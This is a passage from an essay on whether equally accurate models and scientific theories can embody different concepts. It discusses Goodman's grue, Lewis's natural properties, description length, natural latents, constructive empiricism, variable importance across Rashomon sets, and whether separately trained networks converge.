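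These formulas are probably not five alien theories of gravity, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules that worked for particular tasks and subsets of the data. The network therefore looks more like Hooker and Hooker's naked predictor than their Martian, which had one long theory that applied to every planet.

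The data may also explain part of the failure. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, and a planet's orbit around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass. But the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. The recorded positions therefore contain little information about the planet's mass, which Newton's formula uses and the comparison model received directly. Astronomers break this structural tie with a different kind of data, such as the orbits of a planet's moons. The missing masses can't explain the whole result, however, because a network that knew everything else should still have predicted forces that fell with the square of the distance.

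A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), found that the result depends on how researchers set up the network. The original version divided space into thousands of small bins and had to learn even which bins were next to each other. The follow-up gave the network a few simple inductive biases, meaning preferences among hypotheses that fit equally well. These favoured smoothness in space, continuity in time, and reliance on recent positions. None of them involves gravity, but with them the network learned a Newtonian model based on forces. When it could use positions from a long stretch of an orbit, it learned a Keplerian model of the same task, based on the orbit's shape.

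Vafa and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch in networks trained on the moves of Othello, a board game. When trained further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This grouping of positions is coarser than ours, and it is enough to predict which moves are legal next but not to answer other questions, such as which player has more pieces.

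These tests can separate models that behave differently on them, but models that pass may still tie, since they could reach the same correct forces through different intermediate quantities. Failing is also ambiguous, because the method that Vafa and colleagues used compares a network with an existing theory, checking whether the network treats situations alike when the theory does. The method can recognise Newton's theory in unfamiliar variables if they group situations the same way. But a network with a different, good way of grouping them would get a low score, as would a network with no theory. The five conflicting formulas suggest that the orbit network had no theory. To make the case for a good alternative, someone would have to find the network's own grouping and show that it keeps working on solar systems and tasks outside the training data.

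## The view that one set of concepts is better even when the fit is equal

Suppose someone did find the orbit network's own way of grouping solar systems, and it fitted every recorded orbit as well as Newton's theory does. Many philosophers would hold that one grouping could still be better than the other, because some concepts pick out real similarities between things and others are arbitrary. The standard example of an arbitrary concept is Goodman's "grue".

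### Green and grue

Goodman set out the example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). His definition uses a future time t, say the start of 2050. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. In *Goodman's original definition of grue*, Chow collects Goodman's exact wordings and argues that grue things don't change colour at t, although people often read the definition that way. A green emerald that a jeweller examined in 2020 is grue, and it stays green after 2050. An emerald that nobody examines until 2051 is grue only if it is blue.

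Every emerald examined so far has been green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second hypothesis implies that emeralds first dug up after 2050 will be blue. Nobody expects that, and Goodman asked why we treat the first hypothesis as a reasonable prediction and not the second.

The hypotheses are not empirically equivalent, since a single emerald first examined after t would decide between them. But if the new emeralds turn out green, we can define another predicate in the same way with 2060 as the cutoff, and the hypothesis that uses it will fit everything observed up to then. We can repeat this with a later date each time new observations rule out the previous alternative.

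We might reply that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that this depends on the language we start from. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t that are blue, and to other things that are green. If we start with "grue" and "bleen", we have to mention the date to define "green" and "blue".

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
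| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define our words, so "green" would look like the artificial word to them. In their terms, a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

Goodman's solution was that "green" is entrenched, because people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" in any. The advantage of "green" then comes from how people have used the word, not from the emeralds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* attributes to him the view that there are no privileged systems of representation, which fits this solution. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, objects that nobody knows how to count past successes. For example, it is unclear whether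 an experiment that someone repeats at home thousands of times a day counts for as much as one that took CERN twenty years to prepare. An old theory with many exceptions would also be more entrenched than a simple new one, but scientists often prefer the new one.

### Properties that mark real divisions

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, attributed the difference between better and worse concepts to the world instead. He counted any class of things, however miscellaneous, as a property. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties, and merely sharing one doesn't make them similar. Properties in this sense, he wrote, "carve reality at the joints – and everywhere else as well". He singled out as natural the small minority of properties that make things resemble each other and matter to what they can cause.

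Naturalness comes in degrees. Being electrically charged is more natural than being green, which is more natural than being grue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, defenders of naturalness consider it objective, in the sense that green would still be more natural than grue even if people had very different interests or had never existed.

Lewis needed natural properties partly to explain what a law of nature is. He thought the laws are the regularities in whichever system of truths about the world best balances simplicity against the amount of information it gives. He saw that a theory's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Given any theory S, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S is true, and then state the whole theory as "everything is F". He therefore proposed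 comparing theories only in a vocabulary whose basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties.

The main objection is that we have no way to identify natural properties independently of our theories. Lewis held that physicists discover natural properties and laws together. For example, they posited the "colours" of quarks in order to posit the laws in which those properties figure. But they judged those laws satisfactory partly because the laws were simple, and on Lewis's account we can judge simplicity properly only in a natural vocabulary. Physicists with a grue-like vocabulary could follow the same procedure, find the laws stated in their own terms simplest, and conclude that their own properties were the natural ones. Scorzato raises the related objection that if our only reason for calling a property natural is that it appears in our best theories, we can't use naturalness to decide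 which theories are best.

The history of jade shows a similar difficulty. In the nineteenth century the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that people were using "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Being jade is therefore presumably less natural than being turquoise, but nobody could have known this earlier. If naturalness determines how much evidence a generalisation needs, people before Damour should have been more cautious in generalising about jade than about turquoise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems wrong, since they had no reason to treat the two differently.

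Lewis could reply that there is a fact about which properties are natural, even though we may not know it. His example was physicists' discovery that neutrinos are not all alike. Everyone already knew that different neutrinos belong to different classes, because any collection of neutrinos is a class, but it was a surprise that some *natural* property distinguishes them. This is a good reason to think that some groupings really are better than others, but it doesn't help a scientist choose between two groupings without further evidence. Philosophers also dispute how much of what Lewis used natural properties to explain actually requires them. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* develops versions of his accounts of laws, causation and reference that manage without perfectly natural properties.

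### Counting bits

Another approach is to measure simplicity directly. We write down a hypothesis H in some fixed code, add whatever extra information someone would need to recover the data D from it, and prefer the hypothesis with the smallest total:

total length = L(H) + L(D given H).

A complicated hypothesis makes the first term large, and a poor fit makes the second term large. When two hypotheses fit equally well, their second terms are equal, so the first term decides between them. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle.

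In a language with sixteen words, each word takes 4 bits to encode. Suppose a date takes another 16 bits. "All emeralds are green" then takes 8 bits, for "emerald" and "green". "All emeralds are grue" takes 32 bits, for "emerald", "if examined before", the date, "green" and "blue". If the language's colour words are "grue" and "bleen" instead, the two lengths are swapped.

| Hypothesis | Language with "green" and "blue" | Language with "grue" and "bleen" |
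|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 8 bits | 32 bits |
| All emeralds are grue | 32 bits | 8 bits |

A common convention is to halve a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit. The 24-bit difference then makes green about 17 million times as probable as grue in the first language, and the reverse in the second.

However, there is a limit to how much a change of language can matter. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a general theory of description length. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that outputs x. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

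|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because we can write an interpreter in language A that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so K_A(x) can't exceed K_B(x) by more than the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and neither interpreter depends on x.

With enough of the right data, the choice of language stops mattering. Suppose that 2050 passes and miners keep finding green emeralds. Speakers of the grue language can keep their hypothesis only by listing exceptions to it. If each exception costs 4 bits, the seventh brings the total to 36 bits, and "all emeralds are green" becomes the shorter account at 32 bits, even in their language. Moving the date to 2060 wouldn't help, because they would have to mention both 2050 and 2060, which would take 56 bits.

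But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the constant is small. For any finite dataset, someone can design a language in which a perverse hypothesis that fits the data has a one-word name, as Lewis's F does. Examining more emeralds before t won't help either, because both hypotheses predict them equally well and the gap stays at 24 bits. We need a tie-breaker only when the fit is equal, and then the choice rests entirely on the difference in length between the hypotheses, which depends on the language.

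### Starting from what we can measure

Scorzato regards this dependence on language as "fatal" to using Kolmogorov's measure for choosing between theories. He proposes restricting which rewritings of a theory count. A theory must specify which quantities are assumed to be directly measurable, and how precisely. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. A theory's complexity is then the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation, in any language.

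This would achieve nothing if people could declare grue directly measurable. Scorzato therefore adds a rule that a single direct measurement must give a central value with a convex range of error around it. A range is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points. A thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C, but it can't be "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C".

Grue breaks this rule near t. Suppose a geologist examines a new emerald at around midnight as 2050 begins, with a clock that may be wrong by a minute. Her colour meter shows green. In our terms she has one unbroken range, green and within a minute of midnight. In the other language she has two separate ranges, grue and before midnight or bleen and after midnight. She could make the range convex by also allowing "grue and after midnight" and "bleen and before midnight", but both mean that the emerald is blue, which her meter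 has ruled out. She could instead drop one of the two ranges, but then she would be claiming to know the time more precisely than her clock allows.

Scorzato allows that someone might invent a precise instrument that detects grue directly. The instrument would require new laws of physics and at least one more measurable quantity, which would make the grue theory longer. A more ordinary problem is that someone who finds an emerald in a drawer long after t can see that it is green, but can't tell whether it is grue or bleen unless someone recorded when it was first examined.

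This asymmetry between green and grue doesn't come from choosing a convenient vocabulary. But whether a range has gaps depends on which possible results we count as neighbours. Scorzato thinks our instruments determine this for quantities we measure directly. He accepts that the choice is too arbitrary to be useful for quantities we can't measure, such as the wave function of a quark. He also claims less than Lewis does. He adopts the working assumption that scientists value concise theories, and argues that his measure matches the choices they broadly agree on. He does not argue that concise theories are more likely to be true.

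### Why every learner needs a preference

A learner with no preference among the hypotheses that fit its data could not predict new cases. Suppose it has to predict a yes-or-no label from three yes-or-no features. The features have 8 combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After the learner has seen the labels for five combinations, 8 rules still fit. For each of the three remaining combinations, four rules predict "yes" and four predict "no". To choose among them, the learner needs a preference, called an inductive bias. The bias may be explicit, like the penalty on leaves in TreeFARMS, or a side effect of how a network is built and trained.

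In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) disputes the popular claim that machine learning lets data "speak for themselves". Researchers bring in assumptions when they formulate a problem, collect and clean the data, and design, train and evaluate a model. Andrews argues that researchers who try to ignore their assumptions mistake arbitrary modelling choices for discoveries.

People disagree about whether such preferences help us find the truth. On one view, a bias amounts to an assumption about the world and is good if the assumption is true. For example, the orbit network that learned a Newtonian model had biases towards smoothness in space and continuity in time, and planets do move smoothly and continuously. But as David Hume argued, we can't show from past data that an assumption will hold in new cases without assuming that new cases resemble past ones. Van Fraassen avoids this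 problem by treating simplicity as a convenience that gives us a reason to use a theory but not to believe it.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that these preferences also express social and political values, an argument Sterkenburg sets out in *Values in Machine Learning*. Since data never determine which conclusion to draw, scientists and engineers rely on further standards, such as Thomas Kuhn's list of accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson denies that we can separate these standards from social values. In one of her examples, regulators approved a sleeping drug although the trials had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, so women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as the standard case was simpler, but the choice reflected existing male privilege. Values also affect how much error people accept.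 A program that recognises human shapes can be less accurate if it switches on an office light than if it helps a car avoid collisions.

Sterkenburg thinks the argument from underdetermination to values is partly too quick, because designers of algorithms also have reasons that concern truth. But he agrees that they can't act on those reasons without also making other value judgements. This seems right for both examples. Trials comparing men and women could have shown that the assumption about metabolism was false, so there was a nonpolitical reason to reject it. But no fact about human shapes determines how often it is acceptable for an office light to fail to come on. Values don't seem to explain a preference for green over grue, because it is hard to see whose interests that preference would serve.

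### Concepts that another mind must be able to express

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts are guaranteed to translate into another mind's terms. A concept with this guarantee would be better than its rivals in that respect, and the guarantee would not depend on how briefly anyone can state the concept.

Suppose Alice and Bob both observe X₁ and X₂ and assign the same probability to every combination of results. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, but their latent variables may differ. Alice wants to be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

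Her variable must meet two conditions. The first is mediation, meaning X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the variable's value. The second is redundancy, meaning we can work out that value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in two well-separated regions, after the gas has settled down. Temperature mediates between them because, once we know it, X₁ gives almost no further information about X₂. It is also redundant, because each region contains enough molecules to estimate the temperature very precisely.

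Their theorem is that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent, provided that Bob's variable also mediates between X₁ and X₂. Being a natural latent is enough because X₁ and X₂ are independent for any fixed value of Bob's variable. Alice can calculate her variable from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's has just one possible value.

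The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob could use either observation, X₁ or X₂, as his latent variable. Using X₁ counts as mediation, since once we know X₁ there is nothing more to learn about it from X₂, and the same reasoning applies to using X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each observation must determine it alone, as the condition requires.

Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, but Bob's might not be a function of Alice's, because it might contain extra information. For example, Bob's variable might combine the temperature with the exact position of one molecule. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other. This result requires assumptions only about the two agents' models, whereas the identifiability theorems for latent variables also require assumptions about what really produced the data.

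The argument also holds when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. Someone who saw only the second batch would have an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The bias mediates between the batches, so it should nearly determine the majority in the first, and their theorem limits the uncertainty that remains once the bias is known to about 0.12 bits.

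They suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept is likely to carry over into future theories. They also expect learners with limited capacity to tend towards natural latents, because these contain only the information needed to explain the connection. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question.

Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Suppose Alice explains the coach's measurements of height and arm span by a person's overall size, while Bob uses height itself. Both variables mediate, but two people of the same height can differ in overall size, so Alice's variable isn't a function of Bob's. She could round size to "small", "medium" or "large", which would be easier to work out from either measurement. But among people in the same category, the taller ones would still tend to have longer arms, so her variable would no longer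 mediate. An exact natural latent exists only if some feature can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know that feature.

The guarantee also fails if Alice and Bob can't agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, or if Bob's variable doesn't explain the connection between the two parts. A naked predictor might have no such variable. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, so it can't settle Goodman's riddle. If Bob calls new emeralds "bleen" after 2050 but shares Alice's expectation of how they will look, she can translate his words with the table of colours above. If he expects them to be blue, they disagree about what miners will find, and translation can't resolve that.

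## The view that only what all good models share deserves belief

Alice and Bob disagree about emeralds that miners haven't found yet, but they agree about every emerald that anyone has examined. A cautious onlooker could believe what the two accounts share and suspend judgement about the rest. Several philosophers and statisticians recommend this kind of policy for rival theories and models, though they identify the common part differently. It might be the theories' observable predictions, their equations, or the limits on how much any good model relies on a particular variable.

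### Believing only what is observable

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is the best-known policy of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about actual observable things and events is true. For van Fraassen, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A physicist can therefore use the theory of electrons to design experiments while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist.

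Van Fraassen treats a theory as a collection of models, meaning the situations it allows. If a model contains billiard balls and molecules, deleting the molecules leaves its observable part, which is the balls and the relations between them. A theory is empirically adequate if everything observable fits the observable part of one of its models. Two theories are empirically equivalent if the observable parts of their models match. Newton's laws with a universe at rest and Newton's laws with a moving universe match in this way, so a constructive empiricist can believe the observable part they share without choosing a velocity.

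The policy needs a boundary between the observable and the unobservable. Van Fraassen counts Jupiter's moons as observable because an astronaut could travel there and see them unaided, whereas nobody could see an electron. Critics ask why this boundary should matter so much. Physicists infer that there are electrons from tracks in a cloud chamber, much as we infer that there are mice in the kitchen from nibbled cheese and scratching noises. Someone could catch the mouse, but van Fraassen also allows belief in observable events so distant that nobody will ever check them, so belief in empirical adequacy already goes far beyond the data. The policy also doesn't help with grue, because the two hypotheses disagree about the colour of an emerald found in 2051, which is observable.

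Members of a Rashomon set also disagree about observable cases, so a constructive empiricist who knew only that they all predicted well could believe only the predictions they share. At a tolerance of 0.02, all the coach's good equations predict that someone one standard deviation above average in both height and arm span will throw between about 1.86 and 2.14 above average. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but the equations agree on very little about someone equally tall with an average arm span.

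### Believing the relations as well

Realists think constructive empiricism gives up too much, because the success of science would be hard to explain if theories were wrong about everything unobservable. But past scientists had successful theories about things that don't exist. John Worrall tried to accommodate both points in *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989). He argued that we should believe a successful theory's equations as a description of the relations between things, but not its account of what those things are. Poincaré had held a similar view.

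Worrall's main example is light. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects, on the assumption that light is a vibration in an elastic ether filling all of space. Suppose light meets a sheet of glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside at an angle r. For light vibrating parallel to the surface, the amplitude of the reflected wave divided by that of the incoming wave is, apart from its sign,

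sin(i − r) / sin(i + r).

If light meets ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the ratio is about 0.30. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of the light's energy. James Clerk Maxwell later described light as changing electric and magnetic fields, and physicists eventually abandoned the ether, but Maxwell's theory gives the same formula. Fresnel had correctly described how the quantities relate, even though he was wrong about what vibrates.

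This example is unusually favourable. Newton's law of gravity survives in general relativity only as an approximation, so those two theories share less. Fresnel's formula also connects angles with brightness, and anyone can measure both, so a constructive empiricist can believe most of what survived.

To add anything to constructive empiricism, structural realism has to give us some knowledge of the structure of what we can't observe. The mathematician Max Newman argued in 1928, against a similar view of Bertrand Russell's, that we learn almost nothing from knowing only the structure. Suppose we know that five hidden things stand in some relation that puts them in a row, but not which relation. We can take any five things and list their names, and the relation "appears earlier in the list than" puts them in a row. So the claim is true of any five things, and we have learned only that there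 are at least five. The same method works for any structure, as long as there are enough things to fill it. Structural realism would then amount to constructive empiricism plus a claim about how many hidden things there are.

A structural realist can reply that the hidden relation must be natural in Lewis's sense, and that "appears earlier in the list than" is not. This gives the claim some content, but the realist is then claiming to know more than structure, and again faces the problem of how to identify natural properties and relations.

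Structural realists usually take the structure from a single successful theory. Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, looks instead for what all empirically adequate descriptions share. For example, astronomers have established that visible matter can't account for the gravitational effects they observe, but their data don't single out a particular kind of dark-matter particle as the explanation. On Profumo's view, we should believe in the discrepancy and suspend judgment about the particle.

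The persistent features also include how easily two models can be told apart from data. The predictions of the coach's height-only and arm-span-only equations differ by 0.08 in mean square, compared with a noise variance of 1, so a single throw gives very little evidence for one over the other. That difference stays the same if the coach rewrites both equations using the sum and difference of the two measurements. Such facts have real content, but they are about possible observations, so the position is close to van Fraassen's. The main difference is that Profumo counts them as objective features of the world as well as limits on what we can know.

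### How much any good model relies on a variable

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) apply the same policy to variable importance. They define a model's reliance on a variable as the scrambling ratio used with the credit data, so a model that ignores the variable has a reliance of 1. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among models in the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the variable. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model uses the variable much, and analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy.

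We can calculate the range for the coach's equations. Write b₁ for the weight on height and b₂ for the weight on arm span. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, give a general formula for linear equations, which in this case becomes

increase in error from scrambling height = 2b₁(1.99 − 0.99b₂).

Here 1.99 is the covariance between height and distance, and 0.99 is the correlation between height and arm span.

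| Equation | Error | Error with height scrambled | Reliance on height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| Height only | 1.02 | 8.98 | 8.8 |
| Arm span only | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.0 |

At a tolerance of 0.02, no other good equation has a reliance on height noticeably outside the range spanned by the last two rows, so the model class reliance for height is 1.0 to 8.8. The range for arm span is the same, because the two variables play identical roles.

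These two ranges alone don't show that the coach needs at least one of the measurements. Dong and Rudin therefore record each good model's reliance on every variable as a single point, and call the resulting set of points a variable importance cloud. Here the cloud slopes downwards, because equations that rely less on height rely more on arm span. One can also scramble the two measurements as a pair, giving each thrower someone else's height and arm span together. Every good equation then has a reliance on the pair of between about 8.3 and 9.4. So the good equations share a heavy reliance on the two measurements taken together.

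Scrambling height alone also creates imaginary people who are very tall but have very short arms. Fisher and colleagues offer a second measure, which scrambles height only among people with the same arm span. It measures how much an equation gains from information in height that arm span doesn't carry. For the coach's equations, it ranges from 1.00 to about 1.08, so none of them gains much.

Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. They took a flexible class of models for predicting COMPAS scores and found how much the good ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This inference assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on those variables to the same degree as COMPAS.

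The good models share less on the FICO credit data. For each of the three variables compared earlier, at least one of the four models has a reliance of 1.01 or less, so not every good model needs that variable. Including more good models could only widen the ranges of reliance.

The models don't agree on the form of the relationship either. Rudin and colleagues also fitted a decision tree with seven leaves and a model that adds up separate scores for 11 features, both about 72% accurate. The tree works entirely by combining conditions on several features, while in the additive model no feature changes the effect of another. There may still be groups of overlapping credit variables that every good model needs, as with height and arm span, but measuring reliance on one variable at a time wouldn't reveal them.

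### Reporting every value the data allow

Economists have a similar policy for quantities that the data can't determine exactly. In partial identification, which Charles Manski did much to develop, researchers report the whole range of values consistent with the data and the assumptions they are willing to make.

Suppose that in the survey on exercise and sleep, half the people exercise, 70% of the exercisers sleep well, and 50% of the others do. The exercisers who sleep well make up 35% of the whole group. If everyone exercised, the other half might all sleep well, or none of them might, so between 35% and 85% of the group would sleep well. By the same reasoning, between 25% and 75% would sleep well if nobody exercised. The effect of everyone exercising, compared with nobody exercising, therefore lies between a loss of 40 percentage points (35 − 75) and a gain of 60 (85 − 25).

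A larger survey would not narrow this range, because for each value in it there is an account of how exercise affects people that fits the survey perfectly. This is why Parikh describes partial identification as the Rashomon effect with a tolerance of zero. Assuming that exercise never makes anyone sleep worse does narrow the range, to between 0 and 60 points, because the effect then can't be negative. Anyone who doubts the assumption can go back to the wider range.

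This is more reliable than model class reliance in one respect, because the range for exercise makes no assumption about the form of the relationship. The coach's ranges cover only linear equations, so a good model of another kind might fall outside them. But we can't even tell from the range for exercise whether exercise helps.

### Whether success shows that a network is accurate

Realists have an argument against so much caution. Hilary Putnam said that realism is the only view on which the success of science isn't a miracle. In 2024 Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel extended this no-miracles argument to AI. Networks don't contain sentences that could be true, so the three philosophers replaced approximate truth with accurate representation, the kind a map can provide. They claimed only that the argument works as well for AI systems as for theories. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd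 for AI could take that as a reason to reject the original argument.

Their version uses probabilities. Suppose that 90% of accurate systems succeed and only 10% of inaccurate ones do. It doesn't follow that a successful system is probably accurate, because accurate systems might be very rare. We also need to know how often systems succeed. If 30% of them do, then the share p that is accurate must satisfy

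0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.3,

which gives p = 0.25. Accurate successes then make up 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of all systems, so a successful system has a 75% chance of being accurate. If only 15% of systems succeeded, the same calculation would give 37.5%.

Their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 competition, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of most atoms, while the runner-up's was 2.8. It is hard to see how a system could be this accurate if it systematically misrepresented the geometry of proteins. All three philosophers accept that this argument doesn't show how AlphaFold 2 represents that geometry.

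The Rashomon effect creates a problem for this argument. Suppose five networks predict protein shapes equally well, but their internal states represent the order in which parts of a protein fold in incompatible ways. At most one network is right about the order. At least four succeed despite being wrong, so it is false that systems that are wrong about the order rarely succeed. If we have no other reason to favour any of the five, each has at most a 20% chance of being right. Their success therefore gives us no reason to believe what is unique to any one of them.

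The best reply is to accept this and narrow the conclusion. The argument was about a system's overall accuracy, and a successful system can contain mistakes. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted the position of Neptune, he relied partly on the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the distances of the planets that isn't even approximately true in general. The rest of his reasoning was accurate enough for the prediction to succeed. Similarly, the five networks might share an accurate account of protein geometry and differ only in parts that contribute nothing to their success. Different internal workings also need not conflict, since the two programs that add the numbers from 1 to 100 work differently and neither is wrong about the numbers.

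Defenders can also require more than a good score on one test. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel considered only systems that had made many successful predictions of new cases. The orbit network shows why those cases should be varied, since it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but its accuracy didn't extend to forces.

The reply seems right, but it turns the no-miracles argument into another version of the view that only the shared part deserves belief. It also depends on successful networks having something accurate in common. Equal scores don't establish that they do, so researchers have to examine how the networks work internally.

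In later work the same philosophers defend a weaker conclusion. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) argues from a system's success that it has hidden quasi-representations, which would be representations if they were *about* something. Its example is GraphCast, an AI system for forecasting the weather. Realists and antirealists can both accept quasi-representations. A talk on the new argument, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, mentions two doubts about whether their earlier argument was as plausible as the traditional one.

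This change removes a dispute about whether a network's internal states can be about anything, but two equally successful networks could still have different quasi-representations. The paper also answers the charge that the notion is trivial. Someone might make that charge because, as Newman's objection shows, we can match some collection of internal states in a large enough network to almost any structure. A match is informative only if the network uses it, so that disturbing those states would spoil the predictions in the expected way.

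Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, doubts that success is the right place to start. Researchers who apply an off-the-shelf network use its answers without reasoning about what its parts stand for. Kieval thinks that such a network predicts without being a scientific representation. If researchers choose the design because of what they know about the subject, they have some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that the network's internal structure matches something real. AlphaFold 2 does better than a generic network by this standard, because its designers built in geometrical constraints that any possible protein must satisfy. This earlier knowledge of proteins gives a reason to believe more than what all good models share.

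### What the shared part depends on

Each version of the view requires someone to decide which models count as good, and that decision can completely change the answer. Here is the coach's range for height at three tolerances.

| Tolerance | Lowest reliance on height | Highest reliance on height |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.005 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.0008 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

Some good equations omit height at the loosest tolerance, but all of them include it at the other two. The smallest tolerance roughly matches what 5,000 throws can establish, so a coach with that much data who kept the tolerance at 0.02 would refuse to believe something the evidence already supports. Shrinking the tolerance as data accumulate avoids this, at least when the aim is to learn about the world and not just to find a model that predicts well enough.

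Agreement among good models doesn't guarantee truth. Before Einstein, all the serious theories of motion assumed that two events are either simultaneous for everyone or for no one. Physicists who believed only what those theories shared would still have held this false belief. Similarly, if the police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same offences, every decision tree fitted to arrest records may be distorted in the same way.

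Adding more kinds of model guards against these shared mistakes, but it can only reduce what the models share. In the earlier example with three yes-or-no features, the eight rules that still fitted the data agree only on the five labels the learner had already seen. To believe anything about a new case, we have to exclude some rules that fit the data perfectly, and we can't justify excluding them by what all the good rules share.

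## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same internal account

If we believe only what good models share, we can believe more when separately trained models share a lot. Learners with the same data should often end up with the same concepts on the view that some concepts are better than others whoever uses them, but could easily end up with different ones on the view that many sets of concepts are equally good.

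Interpretability researchers use the term "universality hypothesis" for the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar internal mechanisms. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that large networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they improve. But networks with similar representations may still compute their outputs differently. The most detailed evidence about how networks compute comes from small ones that researchers can examine piece by piece.

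### A network with a menu of theories

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a network called MASS, which predicts a body's acceleration from its position x and velocity y. MASS learns a function S(x, y) that assigns a single number to each state, as energy does, and computes the acceleration from S and its derivatives.

MASS builds 172 terms from x, y, S_x and S_y, where S_x and S_y are the rates at which S changes with x and y. It can use each of these four quantities alone (4 terms), multiply it by one of the second derivatives S_xx, S_xy and S_yy or their inverses (24 terms), or multiply it by two of these factors (144 terms). A final layer gives each term a weight and adds up the results. Each physical system has its own S, but all the systems share the weights.

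These options include both the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian formulations. If S is the sum of the kinetic energy T and the potential energy V, the Hamiltonian formula gives the acceleration as −S_x. If S is T − V, the Lagrangian formula gives it as (S_x − S_xy y)/S_yy. For a spring with mass and stiffness 1, both formulas give an acceleration of −x.

When Fu and colleagues trained one copy on the spring alone, 42 terms had sizeable weights, although the single term −x would have been enough. Most of this variety was only apparent, because if S is quadratic, its second derivatives are constants and a term such as S_xx x is just a multiple of x. They then added, one at a time, a pendulum, a body under gravity, a relativistic spring, and two invented systems. Fewer terms remained, because the shared weights had to work for every system. In one run, the number of terms that mattered for the spring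 fell from 20 to 6 once the network had learned four systems.

They approximated each run's S by c₁T + c₂V, and called the run Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs differed. With only the spring or the pendulum, over 90% of runs were Hamiltonian. From gravity onwards, the runs shifted towards the Lagrangian form.

They also checked how well a weighted sum of the terms in each formula fit a run's activations. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.

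| System | R² for Lagrangian | R² for Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

Finally, they compared 50 runs on each of four systems. They recorded each run's 172 activations in 512 states and found the combination of activations that varied most. This combination explained more than 80% of the variance in 96% of runs on the most consistent system and in 75% on the least consistent. It correlated strongly between most pairs of runs, though some correlations were near −1, where the sign was reversed. They concluded that "two AI scientists do agree".

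### What the runs agree about

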